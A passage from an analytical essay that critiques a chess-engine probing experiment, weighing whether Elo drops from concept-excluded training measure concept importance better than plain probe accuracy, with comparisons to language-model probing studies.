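However, the damage would have to affect the probes as strongly as it affects the matches, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. For the less important concepts, losing every example barely changed the probes' accuracy, so partial damage should change it even less. If side effects accounted for 19% of the variation in Elo drops but only 2% of the variation in the falls in accuracy, they would contribute √(0.19 · 0.02) = 0.06 to the correlation, and the advantage would remain. To explain the whole correlation of 0.92, they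 would need to account for about 92% of the variation in both measures, which is hard to believe. We can therefore probably learn something about a concept's importance from the fall in accuracy, but it is uncertain whether we learn more than we would from plain accuracy.

The prediction error of 3.68 points weakly suggests that some of the same chance variation affects both measures. If the strength of identically trained networks varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, chance in training and in the games would give even a perfect measure of importance an average error of about 4.2 points. A measure can have a smaller error if it reflects how chance affected the particular agent. But with six concepts, the difference between 3.68 and 4.2 could easily be due to chance, and networks may vary less than assumed.

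Running the matches with one set of restricted agents and the probes on another set with different random starting weights would remove the shared luck. The shared damage would remain, since both sets would use the same filters. Erasing the concepts from the regular agent would measure their importance without using any restricted agent.

### How much error each ranking can take

The claim that plain accuracy is unreliable rests on a single comparison. The probes were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, but the Elo drop was 21.7 points for the bishop pair and 10.0 for the knight pair. If the 11.7-point difference were an artefact of exclusion, the comparison would no longer support the claim.

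Correlation between these two concepts can't explain why excluding the bishop pair causes the larger drop. Leaving aside substitution and the other side effects, the knight pair's own effect is at most its whole drop of 10.0 points. Even if excluding the bishop pair also removed all of that effect, at least 21.7 − 10.0 = 11.7 points of the drop would come from the bishop pair itself, which is still 1.7 points more than the knight pair's maximum. This extreme case also partly conflicts with the rules of chess, because it requires that whenever only one side has a knight pair, only one side has a bishop pair, and the rules allow many positions where that is false.

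Damage to a third concept could reverse the order if excluding the bishop pair caused 11.7 points more of it than excluding the knight pair. The queen is the obvious candidate. In the invented overlap table, excluding the bishop pair removed 33% of the queen examples, and excluding the knight pair removed 25%. If the queen's 31.6 points were entirely its own effect and the damage were proportional, the difference would be 8% of 31.6, or 2.5 points, which is far too little. Reversing the order would take either a whole group of such concepts or a network that made up for the missing knight pair much better than for the missing bishop pair.

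Chance variation between training runs is a more serious threat to this claim. Suppose again that identically trained networks vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With chance in the games included, two restricted agents whose concepts mattered equally would then differ by 11.7 points or more about one time in eight. Repeating the training a few times would do more to test the claim than any correction for correlated concepts.

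The same check applies to the other rankings. The margins in the table account only for random variation in game results, and the knight pair's margin is the corrected ±3.4.

| Claim | Difference in Elo drop | Correlated-concept error that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Queen above bishop pair | 9.9 (±5.2) | The queen filter removes 23% of the value of each of the three pairs |
| Bishop pair above knight pair | 11.7 (±5.0) | Overlap between the two can't; 11.7 points from other concepts could |
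| Rook pair above knight pair | 1.7 (±4.8) | None needed |
| Rook pair above opposite-coloured bishops | 5.0 (±4.7) | 5 points of extra damage from the rook-pair filter |
| Bishop pair above five pawns on dark squares | 19.9 (±4.9) | Almost the whole drop for the bishop pair |

The queen's threshold of 23%, or 9.9 points, again assumes that the 43.4 points for the three pairs are entirely their own effects. Damage to correlated concepts could much more easily explain the queen's lead over the bishop pair than the bishop pair's lead over the knight pair, although the two leads are similar in size. The usual trades for a queen make damage to the pair concepts plausible. But part of the bishop pair's drop may be damage to the queen concept, which would raise the threshold.

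The matches never distinguished the rook pair from the knight pair, so they gave no ranking of those two to overturn. They barely distinguished opposite-coloured bishops from the rook pair, and did not distinguish them from the knight pair. The experiment supports dividing the concepts into two with large drops and four with small ones, but the exact order within each group is guesswork.

### The agreement with chess books

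Pálsson and Björnsson point out that their ranking agrees well with chess literature. This is reasonable evidence that the Elo drops are not mostly noise, because the people who wrote the books never saw these networks, and choosing the concepts from the books did not determine how many games each agent would lose.

But the agreement with the books is weak evidence against confounding. Plain probing accuracy, which Pálsson and Björnsson reject as unreliable, also matches the books at both ends of the ranking, with the queen highest and the five pawns lowest. The Elo drop matches the books better than probing accuracy does only in how it ranks the bishop pair against the knight pair.

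Chess writers could have made the same mistake as the experiment, because they learned what matters from games in which concepts occur together. If players often get the bishop pair when their opponents have traded a bishop at a bad moment, some of its good reputation comes from the opponents' earlier mistakes. A ranking confounded by the same correlations would agree with the writers. When they discuss a queen against two rooks, they explicitly treat the queen together with other pieces, so the high importance they give this topic doesn't show how important the queen is on its own.

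AlphaZero is a more independent source than books because it learned only from games against itself. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that McGrath and colleagues' probes detected the bishop pair most clearly late in AlphaZero's training, in the middle to late layers. AlphaZero evidently came to encode the concept without help from people. But this result also concerns probing accuracy, so it can't confirm that the bishop pair matters more than the knight pair.

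Pálsson and Björnsson were unsure how serious the problem is. In the version of their paper in Pálsson's thesis, they write that they took care to avoid harming correlated concepts. That version does not include the statement that the whole ranking agrees with the literature. In the published version, they write only that they were mindful of the problem, and they call for a deeper investigation.

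### Training data with one property held constant

Probes can detect two concepts equally accurately even if one matters more to the network. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact Elo drops, because one clear example is enough to establish it. Experiments on language models, which don't use playing strength, also support it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) controlled the training data to test whether a probe would still find a property, such as the tense of the main verb, if it didn't help the model with its training task. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, they selected only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to distinguish the three answers. They built two more sets, one in which every subject was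 singular and one in which every direct object was singular.

Excluding a chess concept likewise leaves only training positions where c(x) is 0. The language study also had a good control, which was a set of comparison models trained on random samples the same size as the past-tense set (69,652 of the 392,702 original training pairs).

The experiments covered four kinds of model for each of the three properties. Holding the property constant lowered probing accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the random sample, and by at most 2.6. In one model, for example, the probe for tense was right 82.8% of the time instead of 82.9%. In 11 of the 12 cases, the models trained with a constant property did at least as well as the comparison models on test pairs that held the same property constant, so they weren't worse models in general.

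Most of the probes' success came from the models' initial word vectors, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from an earlier system trained on a large amount of text. These vectors already contained a good deal of information about grammar. With random initial vectors, probing accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%, but whether the property had varied in training still changed it by only 0.3 points on average.

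In a further test, the researchers used strings of the letters a, b and c. The correct answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy far above chance. So a network can encode a feature that was pure noise in its training task.

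Selecting past-tense sentences can also cause confounding, because they probably come more often from stories and the random sample doesn't correct for this. The automatic rules for recognising the properties also agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the wrong value will have remained. But confounding is less of a problem for a result that shows almost no change, because damage from the selection would have had to cancel an opposite effect in nearly all of the comparisons.

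The chess result seems different, because hiding the queen or the bishop pair did make the probes notably less accurate. Network size may be part of the reason. In the experiment with strings, smaller networks solved the task equally well but encoded less about the irrelevant letter. Stockfish's network is small, so it may have less room for irrelevant information. If so, the fall in accuracy could be a useful sign of importance in Stockfish but a poor one in a larger network. Testing this would require repeating the chess experiment with networks of different sizes.

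Other language studies reach similar conclusions about plain accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* found no correlation between probing performance and a property's importance for the task. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, and found that current probing metrics couldn't identify which words' representations contained the information the model relied on. The correlation of about 0.7 in chess looks more favourable to probes, but its interval includes zero.

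### When a linear probe misses information

In addition to the Elo drops, the case for neural probes rests on an experiment with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Pálsson and Björnsson trained one that compressed the 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and reconstructed them with 99.7% accuracy. During training, they probed both the compressed layer and the reconstruction for two simple concepts, "White has a queen" and "White has a queen on its starting square".

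The linear probe's accuracy on the compressed layer rose, levelled off and then declined, while its accuracy on the reconstruction kept rising or stayed at 100%. The reconstruction can contain only information that passed through the compressed layer, so that layer must have held the information all along in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. The neural probe tracked the true development of this information much better.

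This result would hold even if every Elo drop were wrong. It shows that a neural probe can be better at detecting what a layer encodes, but the only evidence that it is better at measuring importance is the small differences in the table of correlations. Likewise, an untrained network may not help rank concepts by importance, but researchers still need one to see how much a probe could have read directly from the input.

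### Probes in recent chess studies

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw far-reaching conclusions from probing accuracy alone. They probed a 270-million-parameter chess transformer for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their best probe was up to 86% accurate in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's processing becomes less human-like closer to its choice of move.

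The later layers may have discarded these concepts, encoded them in a non-linear form, as in the autoencoder, or already used them to rate the moves. Lomasov and colleagues didn't remove or change any of the information to see whether the network would play differently. Their neural probe can't show which of these happened either, because it was the least accurate of their three probes for every concept and in every test, probably because they had only 1,500 standard positions and 240 new ones. Following Pálsson and Björnsson's advice to use neural probes evidently requires much more data.

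Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places on the back rank. A probe trained on standard positions recognised knight outposts in 83.6% of cases in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960. They infer that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the concept. Correlated concepts could also explain the drop. If the probe relied partly on a concept that usually accompanies outposts in standard chess, it would do worse where the two occur together less often, even if the network encoded outposts equally well in both variants. A probe trained only on Chess960 did no better, at 72.5%, but it had just 40 examples of each concept.

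Pálsson mentions a comparison of two Go programs that shows probing accuracy can be a poor measure of playing strength. One program had learned by imitating games and was rated about 1900, while the other had learned from self-play and had a reported rating of over 5000. Yet mostly the same concepts were easy to read from both programs, and accuracy was only slightly higher in the stronger one.

Sandmann and colleagues studied chess puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong. In 8,648 such positions, probes could still predict later moves of the correct solution from the activations. The researchers also replaced the activations on the relevant squares, which changed the probability of the correct first move, so the network was using this information even though it chose a different move.
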